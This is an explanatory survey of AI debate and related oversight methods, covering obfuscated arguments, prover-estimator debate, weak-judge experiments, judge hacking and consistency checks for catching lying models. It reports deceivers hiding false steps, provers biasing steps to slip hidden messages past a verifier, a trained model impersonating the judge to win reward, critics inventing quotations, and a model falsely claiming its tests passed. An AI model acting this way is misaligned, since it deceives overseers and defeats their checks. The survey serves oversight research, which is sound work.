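In 2020 Barnes and Christiano, who had developed cross-examination, reported in *Debate update* that deceivers could win without changing their story. Deceivers in their physics debates could often build obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which step is false. The honest debater can only tell the judge that each step has a small chance of being false.

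Debate relies on the honest side having the easier task. An obfuscated argument reverses this, because the deceiver only has to write plausible steps, while the honest debater may have to solve a problem that no computer can solve in a reasonable time. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in 2025, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the few things debate still needs before it can reliably reward the behaviour developers want.

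### A number that is easy to test and hard to factor

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, to illustrate the problem. Nobody has published the primes, but a computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime.

It can do this without finding a factor, because prime numbers obey rules that most composite numbers break. For example, if an odd number *N* is prime, dividing 2^(*N* − 1) by *N* always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 can't be prime, although the calculation doesn't reveal that 91 is 7 × 13. (A few composite numbers pass this simple test, so computers use a stricter one called Miller-Rabin.)

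Suppose a deceiver argues that RSA-2048 is prime. Every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the deceiver divides the range from 2 to the square root into 1,000 intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows this from the quick test, but a debater that could reliably pick out the false claim could repeat this on smaller intervals until it had factored the number.

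An honest debater that guesses has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the right interval. The deceiver then splits that interval into 1,000 parts, and the honest debater has to guess correctly again. In the earlier dispute about the number of primes up to 20, the deceiver also had to put its error somewhere in the range, but the honest debater could count the primes in each half to find it.

Random checks by the judge don't help much either, since a 95% chance of finding the one false claim takes 950 checks.

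The judge also can't reject every long argument that the other side doubts, because a deceiver can raise the same doubts about an honest argument. To show that RSA-2048 is composite, the honest debater has to prove that the quick test works. The deceiver can reply that its own argument shows the number is prime, so some step of this proof must be wrong, though it can't say which. Whichever side makes the long argument, the judge sees steps that nearly always hold up when checked and an opponent who can't name the error.

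Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. Their physics debates worried them more. Two honest arguments in those debates had each reached about 30 steps with less than half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to favour the honest side.

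### How to hide an error from both sides

A deceiver can do this without a famous hard problem. To defend a false claim, F, it looks for a related claim, A, that neither debater can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false. It then asserts that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. Because F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false: the first if A is false, the second if A is true. Nobody can tell which without settling A.

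The deceiver can split both assertions again, which gives four assertions, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and each has a 99.9% chance of being true.

Cross-examination catches deceivers that put off deciding what their words mean. But a deceiver with an obfuscated argument can settle every definition at the start. Its copies will then answer questions about claim A consistently. Their answers can't reveal the error, because none of them knows whether A is true. Barnes and Christiano say that their rules, including cross-examination, don't solve the problem.

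The 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids giving the honest side more work by having the debaters go through every step of the argument. That works only if the argument is short enough to write out in steps that people could judge. A model may reach a correct answer from patterns in a vast amount of text, but an argument for that answer that a person could follow might be too long for any model to produce.

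*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considered testing whether the deceiver can answer the kind of question it claims to have answered. The honest debater multiplies two primes it chose and asks a fresh copy of the deceiver whether a certain interval contains a factor of the product. The honest debater already knows the answer, so it can catch a copy that bluffs.

But the honest debater can't always make up a realistic problem and know its answer. For example, knowing the answer to a new proof-of-work puzzle takes as much computing as solving it. A reader also objected that the copy could say it doesn't know. That answer would count against the deceiver only if the judge could tell that the two problems were similarly hard, and the discussion under the post ended without a way to tell.

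### Asking for probabilities instead of errors

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a debate in which an honest debater doesn't have to find the error. (The first version came out in 2025. The current one corrects a mistake in a definition, which three of the six authors found.) One debater, the prover, answers a question and breaks its answer into parts. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

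1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the true answer is yes. A random draw turns this probability into a yes or a no, and the prover receives a small payment if the result matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it under a rule agreed in advance.
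3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. These probabilities imply a probability for the claim that the prover split. If this differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover predicted, the estimator pays the prover in proportion to the difference, on average. If it differs in the other direction, the prover pays.
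5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that subclaim and larger payments.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the payment depends on how far the estimator's probability was from that judgement.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime and splits the range below its square root into four intervals that are equally likely to contain the factor. Each subclaim is that one interval contains no factor. The estimator runs the quick test and gives the main claim a probability of zero. It reports that exactly one of the four subclaims is false and gives each a 75% chance of being true. These answers are consistent, so the prover can't earn a reward for finding a contradiction.

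The prover can still pick an interval and claim that 75% is too low. If a person could check that interval directly, the prover would gain 0.25 in the three cases out of four where the interval contains no factor and lose 0.75 in the fourth, so its average gain would be zero. To gain on average, it would need better information than the estimator about where the factor is. In an ordinary debate, the honest side loses if neither debater can find the error, but here the dishonest prover gains nothing on average.

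The general version of this protection is computational indistinguishability. Two sources of answers are indistinguishable to a debater if it lacks the computing power to tell them apart much better than by guessing. In prover-estimator debate, one source gives the true answers and the other draws random answers from the estimator's probabilities. If the prover can't tell them apart, it can't gain by claiming that a probability is too high or too low.

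Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that such an estimator exists for any given prover. They start with an estimator that treats every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever the prover could use some calculation to tell the estimator's answers from the truth, they adjust the estimator's probabilities to remove that difference. After a limited number of corrections, no calculation the prover can perform will tell the two apart.

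Nobody can carry out this procedure on hard questions, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists, and training would have to find it. The proof's upper bound on the estimator's computation also grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim, so each claim can be split into only a few subclaims. The estimator must also be able to use whatever knowledge the prover has. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarized the work in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and Irving said in the comments that the protection would fail if the prover were a much stronger model.

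### Arguments that can survive a few errors

Estimators can lie too. Suppose the prover truthfully claims that a 99-step proof is correct, and the estimator says that it's certainly wrong. When the prover lists the steps, the estimator can say that exactly one of them is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent with its first answer, but each is off by only one percentage point, so the prover gains very little by picking any of the steps.

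A dishonest estimator has to make larger errors to deny an argument that would survive a few mistakes. Suppose the prover truthfully claims that most of 99 studies found that a drug works, and that 66 of them did. To deny this consistently, the estimator has to say that at least 17 of the 66 studies are wrong. Its estimates for those 66 studies are then off by an average of at least about 26 percentage points, and the prover can earn a reward by challenging one of them.

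Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability and measure it with a number, ρ (rho). If no subclaim's chance of being wrong exceeds some amount, the main claim's chance of being wrong is at most ρ times that amount. For the 66 studies, ρ is about 3.9, so if each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the verdict has at most a 3.9% chance. For the 99-step proof ρ is 99, and the same small doubts could make the conclusion almost certainly wrong. (*K* in the 2023 protocol measures a similar sensitivity for a whole procedure, while ρ measures it for one split.)

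With each split, the estimator can make its lie up to ρ times smaller. The payments therefore grow by a factor of ρ each round, so a lying estimator always loses more later than it saved at the start.

### True claims that lose

Computer scientists distinguish two guarantees a debate can offer. Completeness means that true claims can win, and soundness means that false claims lose. Poor completeness leads to false rejects, and poor soundness to false accepts. A judge who rejected every claim would have perfect soundness but no completeness.

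Prover-estimator debate is sound on average over many questions, whether or not the prover's argument is stable. Completeness requires the prover to have a stable argument and to know the right answer to every subclaim in it. A prover can lose with a true claim if its only argument for the claim is unstable.

After the protocol first appeared, Beth Barnes, who led the 2020 experiments with Christiano, argued in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. She praised the mathematics but said she had always seen this as a problem of completeness, meaning whether the judge accepts honest arguments. The 2020 work asked how a judge could tell certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a judge can always avoid false accepts by rejecting both. Any argument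 in which errors build up, such as a proof that needs every step, fails the stability condition. She also thought the new protocol didn't solve the examples in the original post.

Some true claims may have no suitable argument. Barnes mentions a model that learns to translate a language without seeing a translation. It may translate a sentence correctly because of thousands of faint patterns, none of which it could present as evidence to a person who doesn't know the language.

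Irving agreed with her comment. Brown-Cohen and Irving had already written that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, and that they didn't know whether most questions have stable arguments. They had proved that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, using a method similar to a majority vote. A judge would still have to find out whether the evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest treating mathematics separately. Debaters would write any proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and use debate only for less exact claims.

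Barnes thought stable arguments might be more common than her experiments suggested, because the honest debaters could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Irving said most later experiments were too small or too weakly designed to detect the problem, and that he hoped for more tests with people.

The objection seems right about what remains unsolved, but replacing false accepts with false rejects is still an improvement when a false accept could do great harm. False rejects can also be harmful, since the rejected claim may be a true warning that a plan is dangerous.

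### A simpler protocol and its limits

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) replaced the estimator's probabilities with random checks. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. If the second debater shows that the split is too sensitive to errors, the prover loses at once. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the result, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A person judges the claim that remains at the end.

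If the main claim is false, each random choice has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false subclaim. For example, if the prover says that 66 of 99 studies support its claim when most of the 99 don't, at least 17 of the 66 must be misreported, so the chance that a random one is false is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%. The second debater only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the studies, and doesn't have to know which ones are misreported or estimate how likely each is to be misreported.

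The prover can split the chosen subclaim again, and the chance of still being on a false claim shrinks with each level. If every split in a five-level debate has the same form, the judge can need up to this many debates, on average, to catch a lie once:

| Form of each split | Errors needed to change the result | Chance that one random choice finds an error | Debates per lie caught |
|---|---|---|---|
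| Majority decides, 66 of 99 in favour | 17 | 26% | 880 |
| Majority decides, 50 of 99 in favour | 1 | 2% | 310 million |
| All 99 must be true | 1 | 1% | 9.5 billion |

There are 9.5 billion claims at the bottom level in all three cases, so only the first form saves much work.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol is sound on every question, not only on average. An honest second debater can also follow the same method against any prover, whereas the best estimator depends on how the prover behaves. This should make training easier.

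Even 880 debates may be too few if people make mistakes. Li and colleagues treat human judgement as the truth, so an honest prover with a stable argument never loses. If people misjudged 1% of the final claims at random, an honest prover would lose 1% of debates and a dishonest one about 1.1%. The judge would need tens of thousands of debates to tell the two provers apart reliably.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which means that it can ask what people would say about a claim but can't use any knowledge of how they decide. To be right 95% of the time on arguments of the first form, the judge and the second debater together need at least 790 human answers, counting those the debater predicts as well as those people give. For arguments of the third form, they need at least 8.6 billion. (This assumes that every claim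 at the bottom level is a different question.)

This result supports Barnes's objection, because better debate rules alone can't solve the problem for long arguments in which every step must be right. She sees some hope in debaters that understand a subject well enough to tell quickly where an argument's error would be if it had one. In the RSA-2048 example, a good mathematician can tell whether a step in the proof of the quick test is correct without checking every detail below it, but can't tell which interval contains the factor. A protocol that could show the judge which of these situations the debaters are in might let some long honest arguments win. Li and colleagues leave open whether a debate can use this ability to locate errors to get past their limit.

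### A first attempt at training

The rewards in prover-estimator debate may be too small to train a model easily. If the question splits five times with a ρ of 3.9, the honest prover's guaranteed average gain is only about 1/3,400 of the largest possible reward in a single round. Training would have to distinguish this gain from random variation.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made what they describe as the first attempt to train language models with the protocol. The models debated multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long, and larger commercial models judged in place of a human. Both debaters started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

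Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover often produced subclaims that had little to do with the claim it was supposed to split. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest one trained for only 120 rounds, which took four days.

Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives don't automatically produce the behaviour it predicts, and that the failure isn't merely due to scale. Their evidence for ruling out scale as the only cause is weak, because even their largest model was tiny by 2026 standards and the arguments had few levels. The experiment shows that training small models this way is hard. It included no arguments with deliberately hidden errors, so it doesn't show whether the protocol protects an honest debater from obfuscation.

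### What a correct verdict leaves open

Completeness and soundness concern only the verdict. Holland and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, showed that in the 2023 protocol a prover can win with a true claim and still convey something the judge never asked about.

A correct answer can still reveal extra information. For example, a program may have to find any marked entry in a long list, where one half contains three times as many marked entries as the other. A program that searches at random will return an entry from the half with more marked entries three times out of four, so its answer is evidence of which half that is. A program that can choose where to search could deliberately favour one half to send a message of its own.

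In a debate, the information a prover can convey by biasing its steps grows with the number of steps and with the square of the bias in each step. A prover that halves its bias to avoid detection therefore needs four times as many steps to convey the same amount of information.

Holland and colleagues' check on the prover's average error doesn't add to the debaters' work at each step, but the verifier has to examine four times as many steps to detect a bias half as large. By their formulas, if a debate is ten times as long, the verifier also has to examine about ten times as many steps to keep the hidden message equally small.

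They didn't study the newer protocols, which give a prover other ways to send a message. In prover-estimator debate, the prover writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list information hidden in subclaims as a problem for future work. Li and colleagues' protocol picks the next subclaim at random, but the prover still writes them all.

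## What happens to debate when the judge is much weaker than the debaters?

Theorems about debate assume that the judge can correctly settle the last disputed step. A real judge may misread an argument or trust whichever side sounds more confident, and this risk presumably grows as the gap in capability between the debaters and the judge widens. Experimenters can count a judge's mistakes only on questions whose answers they already know, so they have to create the gap artificially.

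### Two ways to imitate a stronger AI

One way to make the judge weaker than the debaters is to hide a text from it. The debaters read a short story, and the judge answers a question about it using their arguments and short quotations that software has checked against the story. The judge lacks information rather than ability, so this design doesn't test what happens when the debaters reason better than the judge. It also gives the honest debater unusually good evidence. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, point out that without verified quotations a deceiver could make up a different story, and the judge couldn't disprove it.

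The other way is to pair a weak judge with strong debaters and give them all the same question. This includes differences in reasoning, but the gap is often small. The judge may be a slightly older or smaller version of the debater, trained on much the same text. It may already be able to answer the question, or it may make the same mistakes as the debater.

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge questions it without help from an opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, where a model may learn to sound right rather than be right. The consultant was told which answer to defend, and that answer was wrong half the time. A judge who always trusts such a consultant will therefore be right only 50% of the time, which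 makes consultancy easy to beat. Open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer, is a fairer comparison. A judge who gets no advice is another useful baseline, because it shows whether advice helps.

The early results depended on how researchers imitated the gap between judge and debaters. Michael and colleagues hid stories from human judges and recruited mostly members of a university debating team to argue. The judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Khan and colleagues used AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help, while AI judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but when no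 text was hidden, it had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

### When a critic helps a weaker model

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids. Software can grade answers to both.

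A strong model, the proposer, solved each problem, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the debates, another copy of the strong model acted as a critic. It said whether it agreed with the solution, and then both copies argued for their views. In open consultancy, only the proposer argued. In a third condition, the judge saw the solution without any arguments.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't score high by approving everything. They also read samples of transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the solution itself.

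| Debaters and judge | Task | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge did its own checking (consultancy, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |
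| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't produce the same benefit on the programming problems, so the gain came from an independent check rather than from more text.

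Gemini 3 Flash solved only an eighth of the puzzles alone and gained a lot from debate, while Qwen3-4B was much closer to its debater in ability and gained nothing, so the size of the ability gap doesn't explain these results. Elasky and colleagues propose that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objections rather than just summarize them. In the three successful pairings, judges who heard a critic scored within 3 points of the critic. In the other two, the critic was better than the judge at solving the problems but no better at spotting wrong solutions.

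Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so we can't tell whether one failure alone would make debate useless. The wording of the judge's instructions also mattered. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.

The critic's opening statement accounted for almost all of the gain, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. The judges therefore benefited from a second opinion, not from the exchange of challenges that debate theory relies on. The experiment also didn't include a deceiver, because the proposer defended the solution it had actually produced and the critic was free to agree. The results show that debate can expose mistakes, but not that it can expose lies.

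### When people change their minds

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges for their answers before and after each debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten subjects few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words.

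The 507 human judges came from Prolific, and each judged only one statement pair. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general subject. Some judges read a debate and decided alone, some questioned a consultant, and others read a debate and then discussed it with other people or with AI models. Another group read a debate and answered a question about a related claim.

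Among people who read a debate and decided alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92) to 57.6% (53 of 92). In the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The result for debate is weaker than it looks, because that group happened to start below 50%. If reading a debate had only made people guess, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. If 92 people guessed, they would get 53 or more answers right about one time in eleven. The 9-point difference between the two groups' final scores could also easily be due to chance.

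The discussion groups provide better evidence, because their members also read a debate and answered again before they talked. Across all three groups, about 48% of 324 judges were right before reading the debate and 59% afterwards. A group that large would almost never reach 59% by guessing.

Discussion added little after that. Weighting judges' votes by confidence raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, so a verifier with several human judges may get better results by combining their votes than by having them reach an agreement. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4% among judges who answered a question about a related claim, but that change could be due to chance.

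The AI judges began with much more knowledge:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People who decided alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Among the AI judges in the table, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Judges that start at 90% accuracy have little room to improve, so these results are weak evidence of how an AI judge would handle a question it can't answer.

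Carro and colleagues tried to create that situation by instructing some AI judges to hold a false belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% before the debates to 8% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. But the researchers told these judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave them good reasons. A judge that kept the false belief may have been following instructions rather than failing to recognize a better argument.

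The paper's title is too broad, because some of its AI judges improved, as did three of the five judges that Elasky and colleagues tested.

### Is the truth easier to defend, or did the judge already know it?

An honest debater may win because a true claim is easier to defend, or because the judge already believed it. If prior belief explains the wins, debate won't help with questions beyond the judge's knowledge, where people need help most.

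Debates about stories hidden from the judge can distinguish between the two explanations. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges began by giving each answer a 45 to 55% chance of being right, because they couldn't know what happens in a story they hadn't read. Their 84% accuracy must therefore have come almost entirely from the debates.

There is also some evidence that lying takes more work. Michael and colleagues hid from judges how long each debater took to write, because the dishonest one often took longer and the delay would have revealed who was lying. Khan and colleagues found that the same model was more persuasive when defending the right answer, and that this advantage grew as they made the debaters more persuasive. In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. In both studies, the honest debater could quote a text that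 settled the question, so the truth may be harder to defend where no such text exists.

For real-world questions, experimenters have to measure judges' beliefs beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views. They asked them to judge claims such as whether surgical masks block the virus better than cloth ones. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. When a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge ended up wrong about half the time.

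The debates judged by people with mainstream views show how much prior belief matters. The share of debates that each side won depended on whether the judge agreed with it at the start:

| Side | Judge agreed at the start | Judge disagreed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater | 87% | 43% |
| Deceiver | 57% | 13% |

When their judges were equally likely to agree with them at the start, honest debaters won 30 percentage points more often than deceivers. The judge's initial agreement made a larger difference, about 43 points. Both explanations are therefore partly right, and honest debaters lost more often than they won when the judge initially favored the wrong answer.

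Even these figures may exaggerate how much easier the truth is to defend. Someone who starts with a wrong answer may still know other facts that make the honest side's arguments sound plausible. A stricter experiment, which none of these studies ran, would combine the two designs by hiding a story and giving some judges a false summary of it before the debate. The honest debater would then have to correct a mistaken judge who has no other knowledge to draw on.

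### Training with AI judges

It isn't clear whether people or AI models make better judges. People did better on the hidden stories. On the COVID-19 claims, AI judges scored 69.8%, about the same as people, and 78.5% when the researchers gave them invented human backgrounds and beliefs. The AI judges may have known more about COVID-19 than about an obscure story. Kenton and colleagues also suspected in 2024 that training gives models less practice at weighing opposing arguments than at answering questions.

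Human judges are too slow and expensive to rate every answer in a large training run, so developers who train models through debate will probably use AI judges for most of the ratings. If a judge has a systematic weakness, the model being trained can learn to exploit it.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics without debate, using an AI judge's approval as the only reward. In one case, a judge six times the size of the model went from accepting 57% of its answers to accepting 91%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

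In Wang's tests, models exploited a judge less when it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to fool its judge 3.5 times sooner than a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to fool a more accurate judge, even though the more accurate judge had a smaller size advantage, at about five times its model's size. This suggests that a judge's accuracy matters more than its size advantage over the model, but Wang tested only twelve pairings and could not formally separate the two effects.

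A critic can limit the damage. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. Without a critic, the model learned to add text impersonating the judge or a critic, and it did this in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell.

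The researchers then trained the same model to play both the solver and a critic, which got a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The 2-point gain is small, but avoiding the later decline may matter more. When nobody knows the right answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't stop training at that point.

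Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of critiques. In early trials the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

The judge was easily swayed when the researchers stopped it from reasoning before it answered and limited its reply to 50 words. The critic often invented quotations or claimed that the solver had misread the problem. When the solver could reply, its accuracy returned almost to its level with the normal judge. Rebuttals made no difference in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, but their critic wasn't trained to win, so it made fewer false objections that needed an answer.

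Carro and colleagues warn against relying on AI judges alone where mistakes would be serious. That seems sensible, though the training experiment shows that a weaker AI judge can be useful with the right limits. That experiment is the only one of these to train models through debate, and it covers only mathematics. On a political or ethical question, the judge and the debaters may share a false belief from their training data. The judge would already agree with a deceiver who argued for that belief, and the critic might not object.

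Before using an AI judge, a developer can test it on questions with known answers. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring whether the critic spots errors better than the judge does, and whether the judge still checks solutions itself after reading a critique. Human judges could also decide a sample of the debates, to show whether the AI judge makes mistakes that people don't.

### Questioning a model without an opponent

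Most people who use an AI model have no second model to argue against it, which puts them in the position of a judge in a consultancy. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The consultant had read the whole story and could choose what to reveal.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, suggest taking that choice away from the model. Suppose a model outputs a conference schedule with a claim that it has no conflicts. Before asking the model anything, the organizer lists every requirement, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. The organizer then picks requirements at random, asks the model for the entries that show each one is met, and compares those entries with the original records. The organizer rejects the schedule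 after one failed check and accepts it only after enough checks have passed.

If a bad schedule breaks at least 20 of 100 requirements, 14 random checks keep the chance of accepting it below 5%, regardless of the model's output. If it may break only one, the organizer needs 299 random checks and would do better to check all 100 requirements in order.

Zhang and colleagues' formulas also account for mistakes people make while checking. If the organizer carries out each check correctly 99% of the time, 14 checks are still enough for the schedule with many errors, and a correct schedule has at least an 87% chance of passing. The organizer needs 302 checks to rule out a single conflict. If every slip makes a good entry look bad, a correct schedule has about a 5% chance of passing all 302.

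The method has no opponent to point out a rare error, so it works best when errors are common or software can do the checking. It also needs a complete list of requirements, which is easier to write for a schedule than for legal advice.

Zhang and colleagues tried a looser form of questioning on difficult exam questions, with a second AI model in place of the person. Answers that the second model accepted without asking for changes were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others. Because no person did the checking, the experiment doesn't show how often people would make mistakes.

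## Can follow-up questions catch a model that lies?

The conference organizer could compare the model's answers with the original records. But often no records exist, or reading them is the work the model was supposed to save. A verifier can then still ask more questions and check whether the answers are consistent with each other.

The argument for asking follow-up questions is that an honest party's answers all come from one belief, so they tend to agree without planning. A liar has to work out what each answer would be if the lie were true.

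Suppose a model writes a program, never runs its tests, and tells the user that all 40 passed. The user can check the claim with a consistency probe, which is a set of linked questions. The user asks how many tests covered logging in, how many covered payments and how many covered everything else. The user also asks how long the whole run took and how long the slowest test took. A model that ran the tests can copy each number from the log, but a model that didn't has to invent three counts that add up to 40 and two times that make sense together. If the user puts each question to a separate copy of the conversation, as in the cross-examination of debaters, no copy can see the numbers the others made up.

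Psychologists have studied the same idea in interviews with people. Aldert Vrij and colleagues argued that lying usually takes more mental effort than telling the truth, and that interviewers can exploit this. People who plan to lie prepare for the obvious questions, so the interviewer asks an unexpected one, such as where everyone sat at a lunch that two suspects claim to have shared. The interviewer can also ask for the story in reverse order, which takes more effort. Both methods tend to help interviewers tell liars from honest people, though far from perfectly.

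Models may not be as vulnerable to follow-up questions as people are. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that interrogation works on people partly because lying makes them stressed. Nobody knows whether anything inside a model changes as reliably when it lies. A model can also draft its false story in hidden reasoning before it answers, and one that can write the program can easily invent five consistent numbers. However, a verifier can reset a model and ask it thousands of questions, which an interrogator can't do with a human suspect.

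Researchers use follow-up questions in two ways. Logical checks test whether a set of answers can all be true. Lie detectors look for a pattern that tends to appear after a lie, even if no answer contradicts another.

### Checking whether the answers can all be true

If a model gives an event a 70% chance of happening, it should give a 30% chance that it won't happen. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used rules like this to test models on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In one example, a model estimates the probability that more than half of the US Senate will be women in 2035, and the probability that half or fewer will be. If the two probabilities don't add up to 100%, at least one is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

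GPT-3.5-turbo missed by more than 20 percentage points on 52.6% of 175 such pairs, and GPT-4 did so on 10.9%. Telling GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering cut its rate to 2.9%. But the instruction didn't make GPT-4 more consistent on reworded questions or conditional probabilities, so a model can get better at one check without becoming more consistent in general.

Fluri and colleagues also found contradictions in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. Rotating or mirroring the board, which makes no difference to who is winning, sometimes changed its estimate of a player's chances by up to 69%. The program had nobody to deceive, so a contradiction is evidence of a mistake but isn't enough to show that a model lied.

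Recent models pass the simple checks, but a harder check involves a hidden cause, such as whether a news source is careful. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the source is careful, a 90% chance that its report is true if the source is careful, and a 50% chance that the report is true if it isn't. To be consistent, the model must put the overall chance that the report is true at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for numbers like these in separate conversations and compared each direct answer with the calculated one. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro gave inconsistent answers to some questions however Potash worded them.

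Those contradictions are useful signs of error. When a model's direct answer strongly disagreed with its calculated answer, the direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth (measured in log-odds) as when the two nearly agreed.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured contradictions by how much a bettor could earn from them. In one case, a model gave a 40% chance that a stock's return would fall in one range, 38.33% for the next range, and 81.67% for the two combined. If a winning bet pays $1, someone who buys the first two bets and sells the third gains about 3 cents whatever the stock does. Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% to 20% of the money staked. Adding questions that linked two stocks or several days increased the profit even for the most consistent model.

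None of these models had a reason to lie, so a verifier who treated every contradiction as a lie would reject honest models, and more of them as the questions got harder. Easier questions cause fewer false rejections, but nearly every recent model passes them, and a lying model presumably would too.

### A coherent story can still be false

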